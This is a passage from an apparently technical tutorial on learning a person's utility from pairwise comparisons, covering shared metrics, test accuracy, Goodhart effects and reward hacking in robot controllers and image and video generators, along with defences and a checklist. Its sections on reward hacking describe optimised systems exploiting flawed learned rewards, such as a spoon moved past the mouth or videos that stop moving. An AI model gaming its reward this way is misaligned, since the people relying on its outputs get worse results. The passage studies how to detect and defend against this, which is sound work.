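where p_k is their ideal point and M is the same kind of matrix as in the earlier ideal-point model. We can write M as LᵀL for some matrix L, so learning M is equivalent to learning a new embedding, Lz, in which ordinary distances match people's preferences.

Expanding the formula shows why sharing M saves answers:

u_k(z) = −zᵀMz + v_k · z + constant, where v_k = 2Mp_k.

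The first term is the same for everyone, and the second is a linear utility with d personal weights. The matrix has D = d(d + 1)/2 unknowns, so K people have D + dK unknowns between them. If each answer gave the exact utility gap, they would need an average of at least

d + D/K answers per person.

Canal and colleagues prove that well-chosen pairs achieve this minimum. The table gives the average per person, rounded up.

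| Numbers in the embedding | One person alone | 10 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 7 | 6 |
| 10 | 65 | 16 | 11 |
| 50 | 1,325 | 178 | 63 |

With enough people, learning the metric adds almost no questions per person, but each person still has to answer at least d questions to locate their own ideal point. The outputs also have to be varied enough. An embedding of 50 numbers requires at least 1,326 different outputs across all the questions.

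Real answers are noisy and show only which option won, so people must answer more questions than this. With such answers, Canal and colleagues prove that a total proportional to d² + dK, up to a logarithmic factor, is enough to reach a given accuracy, so the saving from sharing is similar. By the earlier rule of about ten answers per weight, 100 people with a ten-number embedding would each need to give roughly 110 answers, compared with 650 for one person alone.

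The saving is larger if only a few combinations of the numbers matter to anyone. If M depends on r combinations, the total falls to roughly dr + Kr comparisons, or r + dr/K per person. With 50 numbers, three relevant combinations and 100 people, that is about 5 comparisons per person before allowing for noise, instead of 63. The proof requires the number of people to grow with d², although Canal and colleagues believe that growth in proportion to d is enough.

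They tested the model on a dataset in which 48 people had compared every pair of 37 colours. Three numbers described each colour: its lightness, its position between red and green, and its position between blue and yellow. Colour scientists designed this scale so that colours the same distance apart look about equally different. A learned metric shared across people predicted their choices much better than the scale's own distances did, which is more evidence that similarity and preference can differ. The learned metric depended mostly on lightness.

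Sharing the metric gave only slightly better predictions than fitting one per person when each person had answered fewer than 20 questions, and individual metrics appeared to do better after that. The formula predicts a small benefit here, because fitting one person separately involves only nine unknowns when the embeddings have three numbers. That individual metrics later did better suggests these people didn't weigh the features in exactly the same way. The case for sharing is stronger with longer embeddings, but this experiment doesn't test them.

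### Adapting the crowd's utility to one person

The simplest way to adapt a pooled utility is to use it as the prior. Suppose that people in the crowd put an average weight of 1 on some feature, with a standard deviation of 1 between people. A new person compares two outputs that differ by 1 in that feature and are otherwise the same, and picks the one with less of it. As in the earlier one-weight example, we can find the most probable weight by setting a slope to zero, which gives

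w = 1 − s² × n / (1 + e^(−w)),

where s is the standard deviation between people and n is the number of such answers. With s = 1, the most probable weight is 0.40 after one answer, 0 after two and −0.51 after four. If people in the crowd were more alike, with s = 0.5, it would take eight answers to reach 0. The crowd's data therefore tell us both where to start and how quickly to move away from the average, as long as we can estimate s from answers with identifiers.

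*Personalize at Test Time* applies adaptation to image generation by fitting one person's weights on a set of existing reward scores. In tests with five kinds of simulated user, the weighted combination predicted about 90% of new answers and always beat the best single score. The test was easy because each simulated user's true utility was a weighted sum of the same scores, and the users' answers had no errors. For a real person, the rule of ten answers per weight suggests about 50 answers for five scores, or fewer with a good prior from the crowd.

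Other methods don't fit any new weights for the individual. *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation* (2025) describes one that needs only a few of the person's earlier comparisons. It first generates an explanation of why the person preferred each winner. A reward model then uses these explanations to infer the person's criteria and judge a new pair. This can work with so few answers because the model has already learned many common reasons for liking an image. However, it may generate a plausible reason that isn't the person's own. *Learning User Preferences for Image Generation Model* (2025) uses images the person liked and disliked, and reports better personalised results than ViPer, an earlier method that also predicts taste from reference images.

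The gains for real people have been modest so far. In *Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), the personalised model PAMELA ordered an average of 66.3% of each person's pairs correctly. HPSv3, which gives everyone the same utility, scored 64.3%. If these people were as consistent as those who rated images twice in the study by Hayashi and colleagues, a perfect model of each person's taste would score about 77%. PAMELA would then have closed about a sixth of the gap between HPSv3 and a perfect model.

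Even so, 64% is a good start for a model trained on none of the person's answers. Bethi and colleagues' models of individual tastes in paintings were less accurate even after training on pairs from each person's own ratings, although the images and people were different. For generated images, a sensible starting point is therefore to include a pooled reward model's score as a feature in the personal utility, with a positive prior weight. The person's answers can then correct that weight and the weights on measured attributes such as tilt, which the crowd may have ignored.

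For simulator results and other specialised outputs, there is usually no large group whose answers can be used. A team of ten engineers could still share a metric, which with a ten-number embedding would reduce the unknowns per person from 65 to about 16. If they don't have time to answer enough comparisons for that, they can pool their answers into one utility, but they should first each compare the same 20 or 30 pairs to see how often they disagree.

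## Testing the learned utility before optimising it

A search returns the outputs with the highest predicted utility, which tend to be ones whose utility the model overestimates. Before relying on a search, we therefore need to know both how well the learned utility predicts ordinary choices and how good its top-ranked outputs actually are.

### Reading pairwise accuracy

Because people don't always repeat their own answers, even a perfect model has a pairwise accuracy below 100%. If a person repeats a share s of their answers, the highest possible accuracy is between

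s and (1 + √(2s − 1))/2.

In the earlier example of 82% agreement, the ceiling is therefore between 82% and 90%, and it is 90% if the person is equally consistent on every pair. With a 90% ceiling, a model with 70% accuracy is halfway between guessing and the best possible score. Swapping the left and right outputs when repeating a pair prevents a habit of picking one side from looking like consistency.

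Small test sets also make the accuracy estimate imprecise. With n independent pairs and accuracy p, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). For 50 held-out pairs and 70% accuracy, this gives a 95% margin of about 13 percentage points, so the true accuracy could be between 57% and 83%. Reducing the margin to 5 points takes about 320 pairs. If the 82% agreement also comes from only 50 repeated pairs, the upper value for the ceiling could be between 83% and 96%.

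A small sample can misleadingly suggest a preference. As a control in *Motion-Aware Reward Modeling for Instruction-Guided Video Editing*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked people to compare pairs of unaltered edits, where neither should have had an advantage. People chose the first edit in 62% of 50 votes, but the 95% interval runs from 48% to 74%, so the result is consistent with chance.

To compare two models, we should test them on the same pairs and look at those where their predictions differ. Suppose they differ on 12 of 50 pairs, and the first model is right on 9 of the 12. Its accuracy is 12 percentage points higher, but two equally good models would produce a split at least this uneven about 15% of the time.

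### Choosing the test pairs

If we hold out pairs at random, most of the outputs in them also appear in training pairs. A flexible model can then do well on the held-out pairs by memorising a utility for each output. If the training pairs show that the person prefers A to B and B to C, the model can predict A over C without having learned what makes A good.

A search has to estimate utilities for new outputs, so we should hold out whole outputs and test only on pairs of them. If we set aside 20% of the outputs, only 4% of random pairs contain two of them, so it's better to choose the test outputs first and ask the person to compare them with each other. If each output appears in several test pairs, the errors are correlated and the formula above understates the margin of error. Resampling the outputs instead of the pairs gives a more realistic margin.

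We should also report accuracy separately for large and small utility gaps. Li and colleagues made edited videos worse, either by repeating some frames, which makes the motion jerky, or by freezing the first frame for the whole clip. A linear classifier using the features of their original reward model could tell unaltered clips from frozen ones 96% of the time, but from jerky ones only 53% of the time. On an equal mix of the two, its accuracy would be about 75%, which would hide the near-chance result on jerky clips. The jerkiness was obvious to people, who preferred the unaltered clip to the mildest jerky version in 96% of votes.

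We don't know the true utility gaps, and the model's predicted gaps are a poor substitute because they reflect the model's mistakes. A model that ignores tilt will predict a small gap between two cups that differ only in tilt, however much the person cares about it. Instead, we can ask the person whether the chosen output is slightly or much better, or group pairs by how consistently the person answers them. If the model will guide a search, measuring accuracy on pairs where both outputs are in the top quarter by predicted utility is also useful, since the search will have to choose between such outputs.

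### High accuracy with the wrong utility

Even very high accuracy on new outputs doesn't show that a utility is safe to optimise. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, using simulated robot tasks whose true reward they knew. In the Reacher task, a two-jointed arm moves its tip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings a spoonful of food to a person's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it scratches a spot on a person's arm.

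They generated attempts at each task by mixing an expert controller's actions with random ones, and used the true reward to decide which of two attempts was better. Comparing every pair among 40, 120 or 324 attempts gave training sets of 780, 7,140 or 52,326 comparisons. The 1,770 test pairs came from 60 other attempts, so no attempt appeared in both sets. They then trained a controller to maximise each learned reward. The table gives the results for the largest training set and for a controller trained on the true reward.

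| Task | Test accuracy | Controller trained on | Learned reward | True reward | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | Learned reward | 45.0 | −42.7 | 10% |
| | | True reward | 3.4 | −5.6 | 83% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | Learned reward | 277.2 | −27.4 | 60% |
| | | True reward | 124.0 | 128.9 | 99% |
| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | Learned reward | 16.6 | −47.2 | 1% |
| | | True reward | 10.3 | 248.4 | 97% |

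In all three tasks, the learned reward is higher for the controller that does worse. The fault is therefore in the learned reward, not in the controller's training.

The Reacher arm folded up and spun because fast movement correlated slightly with success in the training data. In Feeding, the robot moved the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. Nearly all the training attempts approached from the front, so the model could predict the answers from the signed distance between spoon and mouth, which keeps falling after the spoon passes the mouth.

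More comparisons didn't reliably help. In Reacher, increasing the training set from 780 to 52,326 comparisons raised test accuracy from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the controller's true reward fell from −13.3 to −42.7. In Feeding, however, the success rate rose from 6% to 60% with more comparisons. In a running task where the true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, the larger training sets did produce a roughly correct reward, so the failure isn't inevitable.

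Tien and colleagues then varied the conditions:

- Distractor features, such as the joint angles in Reacher, have no effect on the true reward. Removing them all greatly improved the Reacher controller, and performance got steadily worse as more of them remained. Removing them didn't help in Feeding, where the misleading signed distance was part of a feature that really matters.
- Noise in the answers made the controllers much worse while test accuracy stayed high. With random errors of the Bradley-Terry kind, test accuracy was at least as high as with perfect answers.
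- Missing information had the largest effect. In a separate comparison on Feeding, hiding the state of the food from the reward model cut the success rate from 97% to 4%. The robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food on the way.

An embedding that omits a feature the person cares about creates the same problem as the hidden food. Adding a measured attribute to the reward model's input can help. In Itch Scratching, performance rose sharply once the input included whether the robot had scratched the spot.

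All the answers in these experiments came from formulas, and the reward models were small networks that used sensor readings. We therefore can't infer from the failure rates how often a utility learned from a person's choices between images would fail.

### Reward confusion in stored data

Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024), in *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, studied the case where we can ask new questions only about attempts already stored. They designed six small grid-world tasks with misleading clues. In one, an agent carries a glass of water to a goal. The water ripples while the agent moves and settles when the agent stops. Successful agents stop at the goal, so still water predicts success in the stored attempts. A model may therefore learn to reward stopping anywhere.

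Their remedy, IMPEC, has the person build a ranking of attempts. The program picks the attempt whose place in the ranking should be most informative about the reward, then finds that place by asking the person for a few comparisons. That place implies how the attempt compares with all the others, so about five questions give 29 comparisons when the ranking already holds 29 attempts.

In a test with 25 runs per method, IMPEC failed in 2 runs and standard training on random pairs failed in 6. The p-value is 0.08, so the evidence for an improvement is weak. IMPEC had a higher average score than standard training on all six tasks, but the p-value was below 0.05 on only one.

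Chen and colleagues also report that standard training needed ten times as much data to become as reliable as IMPEC. That figure compares 1,500 random pairs with IMPEC's 150, but building IMPEC's ranking took another 150 questions, so the ratio is five if we count questions. IMPEC's main weakness is noise, because one wrong answer can put an attempt in the wrong place in the ranking and create many wrong comparisons. It also needs some stored attempts that break the misleading pattern. If the water were still only at the goal, no ranking could separate the two explanations.

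### The cost of picking the top output

An output selected for its high learned utility tends to have a lower true utility than predicted, even when the learned utility is about right. Suppose the learned and true utilities are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.6, which corresponds to ordering 70% of pairs correctly. With both measured in standard deviations from their averages, an output with a learned utility of x has an expected true utility of 0.6x.

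The highest of 100 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. Of 100 outputs, the one with the highest learned utility therefore scores about 2.5, but its true utility is only 1.5.

| Outputs to choose from | Learned utility of the top one | True utility, correlation 0.6 | True utility, correlation 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 1.4 |
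| 100 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 2.3 | 3.5 |

More search always helps under these assumptions, although the shortfall grows. In a search over 100 outputs, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.9 helps about as much as expanding the search to 10,000.

The table also shows why small test sets are a problem. If we measure 70% accuracy on 50 pairs, the best of 100 outputs could be worth anywhere from about 0.6 to 2.1, even ignoring noise in the answers.

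A Bayesian model can predict the shortfall. If its assumptions are right, the mean of a Gaussian process already allows for the uncertainty and would predict 1.5 instead of 2.5. For that reason, *Embedded Agency* (2019) considers this the easiest kind of selection problem to solve, but it notes that the exact calculation is often impractical. The correction makes the forecast accurate but doesn't improve the chosen output.

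### Why search outside the training data can do worse

The formula assumes that the errors are normal and that the correlation is the same for every output searched. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) tests the first assumption by simulating the selection of the top-scoring output from up to 65,536. The selected output's true utility kept rising with the number of outputs if the errors were normal. When very large errors were common enough, its true utility never rose clearly above average, because the top-scoring output nearly always had a huge error. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) finds that the learned and true values can even become negatively correlated under such errors.

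The second assumption fails when the search creates outputs unlike those in the training data. Suppose a person's utility for a cup tilted t degrees is −(t − 20)²/100, and all the cups they compared were tilted between 0 and 15 degrees. In that range more tilt is always better, so a linear utility orders every pair correctly, including pairs of new cups from the same range. But if the generator can tilt cups by up to 60 degrees, the search will choose a cup tilted 60 degrees. That cup's true utility is −16, far below the −4 of the worst cup in the training data.

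Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect in language models. A large reward model played the part of the person, so they could calculate the true score of any response. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and then optimised against those. The true score first rose and then fell as optimisation continued. For choosing the best of n responses, they found that the gain in true score was close to

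d(α − βd), where d = √(log n − (n − 1)/n),

and α and β are positive constants that depend on the reward model. The gain peaks at d = α/(2β). Independent normal errors can't explain the fall, because they only make the true score rise more slowly. Gao and colleagues attribute it mainly to responses outside the reward model's training data.

### Image and video generators

Reward hacking occurs when optimisation raises a learned utility but makes the outputs worse. It is clearly visible in recent image and video generators, usually after fine-tuning, which changes the generator's weights to increase the learned utility of its outputs.

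When Ban and colleagues fine-tuned an image generator using only their preference model, the predicted utility kept rising while image quality levelled off and then declined. Judged by another AI model, the best version from the run won only 51% of comparisons with the original generator. When they applied the same approach to a second generator, the fine-tuned version won only 27%. Their 64% win rate with all 5 million votes also depended on separate rewards for following the prompt.

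The faults that optimisation produces depend on the preference model. *Step Back to Move Forward* (2026) found exaggerated highlights and contrast after optimising for HPSv2.1, and dark images with blurry boundaries after optimising for PickScore. In its user study of 360 samples, people judging image quality chose images from a method with slightly lower predicted utility 69% of the time.

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, saw duplicated limbs and distorted objects with every reward they optimised. They collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such a fault. The preference model HPS scored the image without the fault higher in 53% of pairs, and the best of the eight existing models they tested did so in 68%. Before optimisation, faults like these may be too rare to affect a model's overall accuracy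 much.

In video, the usual problem is that things stop moving. In *CoRe*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a video generator using a fixed reward model trained on comparisons.

| Training steps | Learned reward | Motion score | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.636 | 68 | 67.9 |
| 500 | 0.673 | 54 | 67.1 |
| 1,000 | 0.742 | 28 | 64.2 |

Li and colleagues found the same in video editing. Fine-tuning on a commonly used combination of quality measures cut motion by 61% on one generator but increased it by 19% on another. Choosing the best of several outputs from an unchanged generator caused no comparable loss of motion. For one person's search, selecting outputs this way is therefore safer than retraining the generator.

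### Defences

Fresh comparisons are the most direct defence, because they give the model data on the outputs that the search now produces. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting the optimisation into k rounds, with new comparisons after each, raises the true score by an amount proportional to log k. The new comparisons reduce the damage done when outputs move away from the training data, but not the ordinary shortfall from selecting outputs by their estimated score. They also don't always work. In a preliminary trial by Tien and colleagues, 50 rounds with 10 new attempts each didn't fix the controllers.

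Su and colleagues refit their reward before every update of the generator, using its latest videos and a fixed set of real videos labelled as better or worse. This requires no new human answers during training. The motion score rose from 68 to 87, but image quality still fell from 67.9 to 64.4. Refitting also required safeguards to keep the generated videos close to real ones. Without some of these safeguards, the motion score fell to 17 within 450 steps.

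We can limit drift by penalising the generator for moving away from its original version, usually using the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the two. Gao and colleagues found that such a penalty had about the same effect on the true score as stopping early. *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) found that image generators trained with and without the penalty had similar faults once they reached the same reward. Stopping early is simpler if the person can tell us when quality starts to fall.

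Uncertainty penalties act only where the utility is doubtful. With a Gaussian process, we can rank outputs by the predicted mean minus one standard deviation. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses disagreement between reward models instead. It applies the drift penalty only to the 10% or so of images that rank highest on the reward being optimised relative to their ranks on two other reward models. The table shows the results after 600 steps of training an image generator to write legible text. The preference score comes from HPSv3, which was not used in training.

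| Method | Text accuracy | Preference score | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original generator | 0.58 | 9.70 | 21.8 |
| No penalty | 0.93 | 8.11 | 18.2 |
| Penalty on every image | 0.86 | 9.89 | 21.3 |
| GARDO | 0.92 | 9.75 | 21.6 |

GARDO kept nearly all the gain in text accuracy without lowering the preference score. But that score is itself a learned utility, so this is weaker evidence than human votes would be.

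Combining several utilities in an ensemble helps only when their errors differ. Hong and colleagues found that training on a preference model and an object detector together made the results more stable, but distorted objects still appeared. Fitting several utilities to one person's answers has the same limitation. If they all use an embedding that doesn't represent tilt, they will agree with each other about cups that the person dislikes.

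We can also look for specific faults. Ban and colleagues examined 205 cases where their fine-tuned generator did worse than the original and found two recurring problems, garbled text and unwanted photorealism. During training, they had an AI model check for both and cancelled any positive preference reward for images that failed. This gave a win rate of 63%, compared with 53% when they instead gave a bonus for passing. But a version trained without these checks won 64%, so the checks didn't improve the overall result. Averaging the weights of the generators trained with and without the checks gave 66%. In blind votes by real users, the averaged generator's rating was 69 points above the original's, which corresponds to winning about 60% of direct comparisons.

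### A sequence of checks

The thresholds below are rough, and they allow for the sampling error in each test.

1. Repeat 50 of the person's earlier pairs after a delay, with the sides swapped. Stop if they give the same answer to fewer than 64%, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. Try pairs with larger differences or a clearer question.
2. Test the utility on 100 pairs of outputs that played no part in training it or the embedding. Stop if accuracy is 60% or less, and go back to the embedding and the form of the utility.
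3. Test it on 50 pairs from the top quarter by predicted utility. If accuracy is below 64%, don't let the utility pick the winner. It may still be good enough to discard poor outputs, leaving the person to compare the rest.
4. Take 20 batches of 100 outputs and ask the person to compare the top-ranked output in each batch with a random one. With a correlation of 0.6 and no errors in the answers, the top-ranked output should win about 88% of the time. Stop if it wins fewer than 15 of the 20 comparisons.
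5. Optimise in short rounds, and after each one ask the person to compare 20 new outputs with outputs from the previous round, without showing which is which. Go back to the previous round and stop if the new outputs win 10 or fewer. If they win 11 to 14, ask about another 20 pairs before continuing. Also pause if a measured attribute, such as brightness or motion, leaves the range of the training data, and collect comparisons there first.

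The first four checks require 220 answers, or nearly 40 minutes at ten seconds each. If the person has less time, the fourth check is the one to keep, because it requires only 20 answers and directly tests the outputs the utility would select.
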